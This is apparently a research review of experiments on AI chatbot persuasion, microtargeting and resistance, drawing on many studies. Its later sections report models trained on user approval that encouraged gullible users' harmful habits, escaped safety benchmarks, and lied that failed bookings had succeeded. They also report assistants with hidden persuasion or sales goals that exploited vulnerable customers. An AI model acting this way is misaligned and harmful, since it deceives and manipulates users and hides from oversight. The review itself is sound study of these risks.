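Trust might predict reported opinion change without predicting real change. The trust questionnaire includes statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". Someone who agrees with this may readily credit a chatbot with changing their mind, and agreeable people may report a change out of politeness. People also answered the trust questions before every conversation, so in later weeks their answers could reflect how earlier conversations went. Because the chatbot had no assigned side, we also can't tell from a high opinion-change score which way the person moved.

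Encouraging people to challenge the chatbot probably made them harder to persuade, so Talk2AI is a better test of people who argue back than of ordinary users.

Other evidence contradicts the "only". In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which did have a control group, even people with below-average trust in AI changed their views. "Susceptible" is also an odd word for people who enjoy difficult thinking. They may have changed their minds because the chatbot found real flaws in their arguments. However, an automatic classifier found fallacies in 14.5% of the chatbots' messages, compared with 17% of the participants'.

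Only about 31% of the people who signed up finished the study. The data paper reports 2,644 registered users, more than the company first invited. Someone who hates having a chatbot pick apart their reasoning had a good reason to quit after the first week, and would be the kind of resistant person the study needed. Others may have quit simply because they disliked writing essays.

Carrillo and colleagues could check whether people who dropped out of their study were more resistant to persuasion than people who finished. They collected 4,447 complete conversations but kept only 3,080, and most of the other 1,367 seem to be with people who didn't finish all four weeks. If the dropouts' first-week answers showed less trust and less opinion change than the finishers' answers, the published results would overstate how open people are to persuasion. Outside researchers can't check this, because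 the public data cover only the 770 people who finished.

### People who never start

Press reports have said that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI. The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for which Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised conversations with a chatbot on Meta's platforms, using one advert that offered a dollar and another that offered no payment.

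| | Paid a dollar | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advert | 8,253 | 14,523 |
| Responded (took the survey, or clicked) | 248 | 650 |
| Wrote at least one message | 102 | 55 |
| Wrote at least two messages | 73 | Not reported |

Of the 248 people who responded to the offer, 73 wrote at least two messages. Most of the other 8,000 scrolled past an advert, which isn't refusing to talk about politics in any strong sense.

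The 248 are more informative. In 59% of their conversations, the person wrote nothing after the chatbot's opening message, which said the topic was college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Some of them may have disliked the topic, but others just wanted the dollar. Since 168 people left an email address to claim it and only 102 wrote anything, at least 66 asked for the money without replying to the chatbot.

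By contrast, few people who already take surveys for money drop out. Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments with over 10,000 people from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. At most 2.9% of those assigned to a chatbot failed to answer the questions afterwards, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% of those who watched an unrelated video. Some of the extra dropouts may have objected to the chatbot, but there were too few to change the results much.

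Chen and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that Prolific users were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta. They assumed the chatbot's effect on the Meta recruits was the same as in the experiments, rather than estimating it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows more precisely who agrees to take part, because its researchers recruited from public voter records. They emailed 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, offering to pay them to use a new AI assistant, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled.

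| Voter record | Invited | Entered the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 43.1% | 51.5% |
| Republican | 26.3% | 16.4% |
| Voted in 2022 | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Average age | 45.5 | 47.3 |

Invited Democrats were almost twice as likely as invited Republicans to end up in the experiment. Researchers can correct for differences like these by giving Republicans and non-voters more weight. They can't correct in the same way for distrust of AI or hatred of being told what to think, because voter records don't show those traits.

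### From volunteers to a population

If people who don't talk to the chatbot are unaffected by it, then

average effect on the population = share who talk × effect on those who talk

Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation produces a lasting gain of 5 percentage points in support. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid advert, 73 (0.88%) had a conversation of at least two messages. The average gain across everyone who saw the advert would therefore be 0.0088 × 5, or 0.044 percentage points. They calculated that showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

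This doesn't tell us how the other 99% would respond if they did talk. Suppose 1% of people volunteer and move by 10 points, while everyone else would move by only 4 points if they took part. An experiment on volunteers would find an effect of 10 points. The average effect across the whole population would be about 4.1 points if everyone talked, and 0.1 if only the volunteers did. A campaign manager would want the 0.1 figure and someone studying resistance would want the 4.1, but standard experiments mostly produce something close to the 10.

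Effects can also shrink among people who do receive the message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert. The median guess was 14% and the lowest was 1%. To be cautious, the researchers used the lowest guess for the video but assumed that the chatbot's effect wouldn't shrink. This gave a cost of about $100 per vote for the video and $48 to $74 for the chatbot. With the median guess, the video would have cost about $7 per vote, so the chatbot's advantage depends on using the 1% figure.

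There is also reason to expect the chatbot's effect to shrink. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, notes that participants may have seen the AI as more neutral in a scientific study than they would in a campaign.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* measured this shrinkage directly. After four weeks of ordinary use, the study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

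The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about a specific payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion's effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point of support, which is within the range of chance, and the conversation's effect to about 21 points.

The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. That 40% would have been higher if the researchers hadn't added economic news and suggested topics to the website after five weeks.

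But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. So lack of exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold difference between open and hidden persuasion, and the weaker effect on people who did receive an argument accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

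Those arguments were short: a typical hidden attempt devoted 54 words to UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had an opportunity to discuss UBI in the last 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, but this comparison was not randomised, because people chose when to talk and what to discuss.

Which group seemed more resistant depended on the kind of persuasion. In the open conversation, people who had opposed UBI moved by 0.22 standard deviations and people who had supported it by 0.42. Under hidden persuasion, the opponents moved slightly more (0.057 versus 0.022), although this difference could easily be chance. One reason may be that arguments for UBI were easier to slip in than arguments against it. The assistant mentioned UBI at least once to 65% of the people it was supposed to win over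 and to 56% of those it was supposed to turn against the policy.

### Whether avoidance is resistance

Some writers think people are well protected because they can avoid persuasion. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, observes that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI models, yet finds no evidence that the models persuade people outside studies. The blogger Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, points out that people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion. The policy conversations in which AI beat expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and few people would talk to a campaign chatbot for that long.

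Weak effects in ordinary life don't show that people are resisting, although declining a conversation can be an effective form of resistance. The 40% who never saw UBI mentioned were planning trips or asking about work, and didn't know there was anything to avoid. The eight-week experiment could also have missed a small effect, because even with 2,566 people in its final survey, it couldn't distinguish a one-point change in support from zero.

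The main reply is that AI built into everyday tools reaches people who haven't agreed to a debate. This matters because of the effects measured above.

| Method | Share who receive an argument | Effect on them | Average effect on everyone targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid survey conversation | Nearly 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Advertised conversation | 0.9% | 0.36 (assumed) | 0.003 |
| Hidden persuasion by an assistant | 51% | 0.07 | 0.034 |

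The hidden assistant has about ten times the effect of the advertised chatbot per person targeted, although it is much less persuasive to the people it reaches. This comparison overstates the assistant's advantage, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and the assistant can reach only its own users. Still, a company with hundreds of millions of users might prefer a weak effect on half of them to a strong effect on 1%.

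Campaigns can also start conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. These texts can reach voters who haven't sought out a chatbot, though voters can ignore them.

Users might respond to a persuasive assistant by leaving. In the eight-week experiment, people with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as other participants. They were paid, so we don't know whether unpaid users would have left.

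Avoidance probably protects people best from arguments about subjects they don't raise. It protects them much less when the persuader wants to influence what they came for. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, people wanted a book, and most chose a sponsored one when the chatbot promoted it. Before they learned which books were sponsored, they valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion valued theirs.

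A pilot for the eight-week experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed to defend it. This assistant moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations more than a balanced assistant did, about five times the effect of the hidden campaign about UBI. The effect was still 0.10 after three weeks but had almost disappeared by nine weeks.

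It is unclear whether people who avoid political conversations are harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues' transcripts suggest that willing participants are more persuadable than other people. But people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably unusually interested in it, and the researchers who ran the eight-week experiment note that such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change. If so, some people who never start a political conversation would be easy to persuade once they were in one. Paying randomly chosen people much more to take part would help settle this by bringing in some who would otherwise decline.

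## Experiments that tailor the message to the person

A chatbot can tailor, or personalise, what it says by choosing or writing a message to fit a person's known traits. Political campaigns call their version microtargeting. In most experiments, the average gain in persuasion from tailoring has been small or undetectable, although many people expect it to make AI far more persuasive. An average gain can still hide differences between people, just as an average effect can.

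### What counts as a gain

A tailored message can work well even if the tailoring added nothing, because a message written for everyone might have worked equally well. The fair comparison is with the best single message:

gain from tailoring = average of each group's best message effect − average effect of the best single message

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and half of its recipients belong to group A and half to group B.

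| Who receives what | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets message 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A gets message 1, B gets message 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Message 1 is the best single message, with an average effect of 4. Tailoring raises the average by 1 point, to 5. Group A gets message 1 either way, so the whole gain comes from group B, where the effect doubles.

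If message 2 moved group B by only 1 point, message 1 would be the best choice for both groups, and tailoring would gain nothing, even though group A moves three times as far as group B. Tailoring helps only when different messages work best on different groups, so knowing who the sceptics are is not enough.

The formula also assumes that the persuader sends everyone the right message. If it mixed up the two groups, the average would be 2.5, which is worse than not tailoring. In this example, it has to classify at least 60% of each group correctly to break even. Researchers can also overestimate the gain, because the message that looks best for a small group may have done well in the test by chance. As with causal forests, they can avoid this by choosing the messages with one set of people and measuring the effects on another.

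### Early experiments

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) followed roughly this procedure in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. They tested adverts about US policy issues, used machine learning to predict which would work best on which people, and then tried the predictions on a new sample. When all the adverts were about the same policy, microtargeting beat the alternatives, such as showing everyone the best single advert, by an average of 70% or more. However, most of the advantage came from one of the two issues they studied, and choosing adverts by more than one trait did not detectably help. A 70% gain is also modest in absolute terms if the adverts have small effects, since it would raise a 2-point effect to only 3.4 points.

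A campaign can use a language model to write a new message for each person. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), an experiment with 8,587 people. They had GPT-4 tailor political messages to people's demographic and political details. The messages changed opinions, but on average the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones.

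Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) got a more positive result in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. ChatGPT wrote messages on subjects from consumer products to climate action, tailored to people's personalities, political views or moral values. These messages influenced people more than messages that did not match them. Much of this evidence is people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which may not predict whether it would change their minds.

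*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent had basic demographic information about the participant. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without it, GPT-4's lead over humans was not statistically significant. This suggests that the information helped, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because, as with the flat tax article, one significant result and one insignificant result can come from two similar effects.

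Pooling the research has not settled whether personalisation makes AI messages more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* included only one study that explicitly tested it.

### Tailoring in larger trials

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in which everyone with an opinion heard arguments against it. One was about immigration and had 1,862 participants. The other was about teachers' political views in the classroom and had 1,819. GPT-4 tried to persuade people in one of four ways:

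- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's demographics and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change their minds

A control group read or chatted about board games. The persuasive messages and conversations mostly moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points relative to this group, and tailoring made no detectable difference. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a smaller gain from tailoring is still possible.

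Of the four methods, the motivational interview is the most relevant to resistance, because it avoids giving people arguments to fight against. It was often the least persuasive method and had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration, although reactance theory suggests it should have worked well on these opponents. Like the other conversation, it also used the person's background information, so combining a profile with a gentle approach did no better than a generic message.

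Argyle and colleagues also compared people with different starting opinions. Some groups moved further than others, but within each group the four methods had similar effects. This resembles the case in which the groups differ but tailoring adds nothing. Some of the groups were small, however. In the classroom experiment, only 49 people with liberal views received the generic message and 63 received the tailored one. If their responses varied as much as everyone else's, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the two messages only if it was at least roughly 3.5 points, so tailoring could have nearly doubled the effect on these people without being noticed.

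The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect a much smaller gain. The researchers estimated that tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), so it probably did help a little. This estimate combines results from putting a profile in the model's instructions, training the model on conversations that included personal information, and giving that information to the reward model that chose the replies. The 11 separate estimates for different experiments and kinds of model ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points.

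In another part of the same research, Hackenburg and colleagues tested tailoring indirectly by randomly varying the persuasion strategy in the model's instructions. One version described all the strategies and let the model use any of them, so it could have told stories to one person and cited statistics to another. The model was 1.37 points more persuasive with this version than with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence with everyone produced a larger gain over the basic instruction, 2.29 points. Either facts were the best strategy for nearly everyone, or the model was poor at judging who would respond to something else. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the audience's values, was 0.78 points less persuasive than the basic instruction.

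In one condition of the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the AI had no information about the voter and was told not to adjust its tone or content to the voter's reactions. It could briefly acknowledge what the voter said, but then had to return to generic reasons for supporting its candidate. Its effect on vote choice did not differ significantly from that of the standard AI, which had a profile of each voter.

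Turnout seemed to be an exception, though personalisation may not have been the reason. The standard AI for Trzaskowski raised his supporters' turnout intentions by 4.4 points, and this effect was 5.2 points lower without personalisation. But it was 6.0 points lower when the AI kept the personal information and lost only its detailed advice on how to persuade. The standard AI's 4.4-point effect may therefore have been partly luck.

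Tailoring can also be clumsy. In one sample reply published with the experiment, an AI supporting Nawrocki praised a voter for understanding how much the election mattered, and cited their "89/100 chance of voting" as proof. Anyone alert to persuasion tactics would notice that the chatbot had access to their survey answers.

### When the profile is wrong

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), people read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. They could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing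 woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, with 642 new participants, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for one tailored to the wrong person. The AI's posts were the same in both experiments, so the different results suggest that any benefit from correct tailoring was small or depended on who was reading.

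People's opinions of the AI's posts were more consistent. In both experiments, they rated falsely tailored posts as less persuasive than generic ones, and correctly tailored posts as about as persuasive as generic ones. Without the generic posts for comparison, the lower ratings for false tailoring would have looked like a benefit of correct tailoring.

Mistakes like this may be more common with resistant people. Campaigns can buy data on age and party, but they have more trouble finding out who resents pressure or distrusts AI. Such people may also be less willing to tell a chatbot about themselves. Caffier and colleagues tested only demographic mismatches, so we don't know what happens when a chatbot wrongly treats someone as a sceptic.

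### Whether tailoring works only on people who already agree

In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to genetically modified food in China. Their 813 participants each raised a concern about the food and asked a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3 at least one further question. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had the participant's demographics, their view of the food's risks, both, or neither. Attitudes became more favourable in all four conditions.

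Only the chatbot with both kinds of information did significantly better than the one with none, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.031). This difference would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons. Xi and colleagues then separately analysed people with favourable and unfavourable views of the risks.

| Group | People | Extra change with full tailoring | Standard error |
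|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 257 | 0.263 | 0.105 |
| Sceptical | 556 | 0.157 | 0.109 |

Only the first estimate is statistically significant, so the paper reports that tailoring helped mainly people who were already favourable. It suggests that an ordinary conversation had already persuaded the sceptics as much as possible. But the difference between the two estimates is 0.106 with a standard error of about 0.15, so the gain could easily have been the same in both groups, or larger among the sceptics. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 13,000 people.

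Among the sceptics, those with more experience of using AI changed less, while those who thought they knew more about how AI works changed more. The first result matches Costello and colleagues' finding that frequent AI users are harder to persuade. But it concerns the effect of the whole conversation, not the tailoring, and experienced users also had more favourable attitudes to begin with. Since every participant had a persuasive conversation, regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern.

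### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Most profiles describe a person before the conversation, but Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot data on people's bodily reactions during it. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset for four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and choose its tone accordingly. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

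While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when sensing was on (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

| Change in opinion | Sensing on | Sensing off |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the chatbot | 25 | 12 |
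| None | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot | 6 | 6 |

These figures are numbers of conversations. With sensing, fewer people kept their original position, and the same number moved away. All the participants were initial opponents, so this is the most direct evidence that adapting during a conversation might help with people who would otherwise not change their position. But there were only 24 people, and some of the movement in both columns will be random.

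The experiment also doesn't show that the bodily signals were what helped. The chatbot without sensing lacked both the data and the instructions about tone. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and the conversations were slightly shorter, so it may simply have been more assertive with everyone. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both data and instructions, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The data therefore affected what the model wrote, but the replies may not have suited the person any better. Wei and colleagues could test this by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, much as Caffier and colleagues gave people posts meant for someone else.

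If the signals help, they might show whether someone who has gone quiet is still listening, which a transcript can't show. But a pulse can also rise because someone is angry, interested or uncomfortable in a headset, so Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the tailored persuader had | Whether the untailored one could respond to the person | Gain from tailoring |
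|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | No | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with personal details | Yes | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Candidate, likelihood of voting, main issue | Barely | None detected on vote choice |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | No | None, then 2.6% of the bonus |
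| Xi and colleagues | Demographics and view of risks | Yes | 0.19 points on a seven-point scale |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Yes | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale |

Most of these profiles reveal little about which argument would persuade someone. Two 50-year-old conservative women may oppose immigration for different reasons, one because of wages and the other because of crime. A model given only their age, sex and politics has to guess which reason matters to each woman, but in a conversation they can tell it.

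One explanation for the small gain from tailoring in the UK experiments is that even the chatbot without a profile could learn what people thought and reply to it, over an average of seven turns. In the same research, a conversation was 2.9 points more persuasive than a fixed message with GPT-4o and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5, about seven to eight times the gain from tailoring. Not all of this advantage comes from adapting to the person, because a conversation also lets the model make more claims. In the Chinese experiment, the "generic" chatbot also had some information about the person, since it began by answering a concern that the person had chosen.

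But live adaptation can't be the whole explanation. If it were, profiles should help most when the untailored persuader can't respond to the person at all. Argyle and colleagues compared two fixed messages, one tailored and one not, and found no detectable gain from tailoring. In Poland, Lin and colleagues removed both the profile and most of the AI's ability to adapt, and still found no significant difference in vote choice.

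The quality of the untailored message probably matters too. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), which reviews earlier research, describes the evidence for detailed microtargeting as mixed when the alternative is a strong generic message. The donation experiments give some direct support for this. When people wrote the posts, the tailored ones got a better response on the "like" and "dislike" buttons than the generic ones. GPT-4.5's generic posts did better than any of the human posts and about as well as its own tailored ones, perhaps because there was less left to improve. For donations, however, tailoring helped human and AI posts by similar amounts.

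The heart-rate experiment also fits this explanation, because its untailored chatbot was weak. It could write at most two sentences at a time, and people rated its persuasiveness low. The same sensing might add much less to a chatbot that can write long replies full of facts.

### What a small average gain means for resistant people

An average gain of 0.43 points is compatible with very different effects on individuals.

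| Who benefits | Gain for them | Gain for everyone else | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.43 | None | 0.43 |
| One person in ten | 4.3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| One person in ten | 10 | −0.63 | 0.43 |

If the one in ten were sceptics, the second and third rows would matter a great deal to anyone studying resistance, and both are plausible. The best single message usually suits the majority, so a minority who respond badly to it have the most to gain from a different one, as group B did in the first example. A short list of facts, for instance, might persuade most people but irritate those who want someone to acknowledge their doubts first.

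On the other hand, some people may resist everything the persuader could say. Someone who rejects a claim because an AI made it won't be won over by a better-chosen claim from the same AI. Every message has almost no effect on them, so tailoring adds almost nothing. This kind of resistance is more likely in people who distrust the source than in people who have specific objections to the argument.

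The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could help to decide between these possibilities, but the published estimates break down the gain by experiment, model and training method, not by recipient. The researchers could certainly compare recipients by starting opinion, which they recorded for everyone, and probably by trust in AI, which was among the personal details they collected. The standard error of the overall gain is 0.11 points. If a fifth of the participants were sceptics, the standard error of the difference in gain between them and everyone else would be about 0.11 × √(1/0.2 + 1/0.8), or 0.28 points, so the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 points. If tailoring helped only the sceptics, their gain would be about 2.2 points, which is large enough to detect.

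The other experiments are less informative. Argyle and colleagues tested only opponents and people with neutral views, and had too few people of some kinds to detect anything but a large difference. Xi and colleagues split their sample by attitude, but would have needed about 16 times as many people. Caffier and colleagues showed every participant all three kinds of post, which is an efficient way to measure tailoring. This design could show whether the gain from tailoring is larger for religious people, for example, but their profile did not include distrust or reactance.

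Hardly any of these persuaders received the information that would help most with resistant people. Apart from the details about trust in AI in some of the UK conditions, the profiles contained demographics, opinions and bodily signals. None of the experiments tested whether telling a chatbot that someone dislikes being pressured makes it better at persuading that person. The small gains so far mostly show that knowing someone's age and politics adds little to a good argument, and they are poor evidence about what a persuader could do with a measure of reactance.

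A small gain in persuasion also doesn't rule out a chatbot like persuader D, which told falsehoods only to sceptics. Xi and colleagues found that 88% of their chatbot's factual claims were traceable to credible sources, but that figure combines all the conversations. They could use their existing transcripts to check whether tailoring made the chatbot less accurate with sceptics.

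## Experiments with simulated people

A simulated recipient is usually a second language model instructed to play a particular person. Researchers can give the recipient any trait they like, including those missing from most tailoring experiments, such as a dislike of pressure. Simulations are cheap and let researchers study harmful persuasion without harming anyone.

These experiments use a real AI system as the persuader, so they provide direct evidence of how such systems behave. The recipient is simulated, so its responses are evidence about people only if the simulation is accurate.

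### A chatbot that learned to target gullible users

A chatbot can learn to mistreat a small group of people while behaving well with everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first paper to demonstrate this. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it further to win the approval of simulated users, whose feedback imitated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

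In the main experiment on targeting, the model played a therapist. The users had problems such as gambling, smoking or violence, and each had a short background listing their age, job, history and character traits. Some backgrounds implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. These users approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits. The other users seemed independent and approved of sound advice.

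Before training, the model gave almost everyone appropriate advice. Afterwards, it encouraged the gullible users' habits but still advised the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible. In one conversation from the project, a trained model praised a pharmacist with a gambling problem for planning to take medicine from work and sell it.

### How approval leads to targeting

In each round of training, the model talked to many simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as each user would. The training then made the model more likely to give replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the worst-rated ones. The table uses invented ratings to show why this favours targeting gullible users, even though nobody told the model to look for them.

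| What the chatbot does | Rating from the gullible 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone's bad habits | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gullible users' bad habits | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.1 points. But the training selected the top sixteenth of conversations for the model to imitate, and in this example those would include the conversations that encouraged gullible users.

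The chatbot doesn't have to be certain that a user is gullible. With these ratings, encouragement gains 5 points if the user is gullible and loses 6 if they aren't, so it pays once the probability of gullibility is above 6/11, or about 55%. A random user has a 2% chance of being gullible. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 90% of gullible users' backgrounds and 1% of other people's. The probability that a user with this phrase is gullible is

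(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65%

so one good clue is enough.

A model can learn to target gullible users from an arbitrary clue. In a follow-up experiment, the backgrounds differed only in that gullible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the backgrounds mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make a model more careful with them at first, so it takes longer to learn that bad advice earns approval.

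The clue can also come from the conversation itself. In another version, half of the users were gullible, but all users started with the same information, so the model had to tell them apart from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with other users. If the same rates held when only 2% of users were gullible, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who weren't gullible. Those users would dislike the harmful behavior and rate it badly, so further training would probably make the model more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on how common gullible users are.

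This reference is mostly about sceptics, who are roughly the opposite of gullible users, but the same process could single them out too. It requires only that two groups reward different conduct and that the model can tell them apart. Suppose people who distrust AI approved more of a chatbot that invented sources, while trusting people didn't care about sources. Training on approval could then produce a model like persuader D, which told falsehoods only to sceptics. We can't learn from the experiment whether real sceptics would reward such conduct, because the researchers decided what each simulated user liked.

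### Why the safety tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Models trained only on users who rewarded bad conduct often scored no worse than the original model. When 2% of the users were gullible, the scores didn't change.

The main reason is probably that the test questions don't come from people with the traits that trigger the harmful conduct. But even a test on a perfectly representative sample of users would give only a weak signal, because

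overall rate of harm = 0.02 × rate with gullible users + 0.98 × rate with everyone else

If the chatbot went from never harming gullible users to always harming them, and treated everyone else the same as before, the overall rate of harm would rise by 2 percentage points, the largest change possible. If it instead harmed gullible users in 75% of conversations, the rate would rise by 1.5 points.

Testing the chatbot with 30 random users would carry a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of including no gullible ones, while testing it with 30 gullible users would reveal the problem almost immediately.

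Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, and both worked less well than they expected. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful conduct in the therapy conversations, even when three-quarters of the data were safety examples. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was solved.

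They also used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes replaced one kind of misconduct with another. In a separate experiment, a chatbot's attempts to book tickets always failed, and it learned to falsely claim that they had succeeded. With this filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel.

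The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered two versions of the same user, one gullible and one not. The reasoning differed between the two, so comparing such pairs can reveal targeting that might not show in a single example, because the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### Larger models and real approval

The harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But those results concern harmful behaviour in general and don't show that the larger models would also single out a 2% minority.

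Companies do train chatbots on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reactions that people gave to its chatbot's replies. Meta trained a model to predict these reactions from up to ten turns of conversation, which is enough context for the model to detect that different users love different things. The model sometimes penalised the chatbot for correctly refusing a request, because people rarely love a refusal. Meta combined the predicted reactions with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and there is no evidence that the chatbot targeted anyone. But the case supports the simulated experiment's assumption that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour.

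### Targeting without special training

Most commercial models, without further training, will exploit some customers' difficulties if a business gives them a sales goal. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 invented situations. In one, an airline customer with very little money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts when it had no sales goal. When it had a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

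A model with a sales goal may pressure everyone, so the researchers compared each vulnerable customer with one whose message was the same except that it stated the opposite. They calculated

targeting = rise in exploitation with vulnerable customers − rise with the matched customers

where the rise is the difference the sales goal makes, and "exploitation" means using the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. Suppose the goal raises exploitation from 2% to 20% of replies to customers who are short of money, and from 2% to 10% of replies to customers who say that money is no problem. Targeting is then 18 − 8, or 10 points. This is the same logic as the interaction test, but applied to what the persuader does rather than to how people respond.

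The results for the nine openly available models were:

| What the customer says | Targeting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| They are too anxious to think straight | +6.7 |
| Money is extremely tight | +10.4 |
| They don't understand the subject | −3.4 |
| They have nobody to talk to about it | No clear effect |

The third row is the most relevant to resistance. The models were more likely to exploit a customer's claim to understand the subject than an admission that they didn't. Claiming to be well informed may therefore be poor protection against a chatbot, which can use the claim to flatter the customer or to argue that they should decide quickly.

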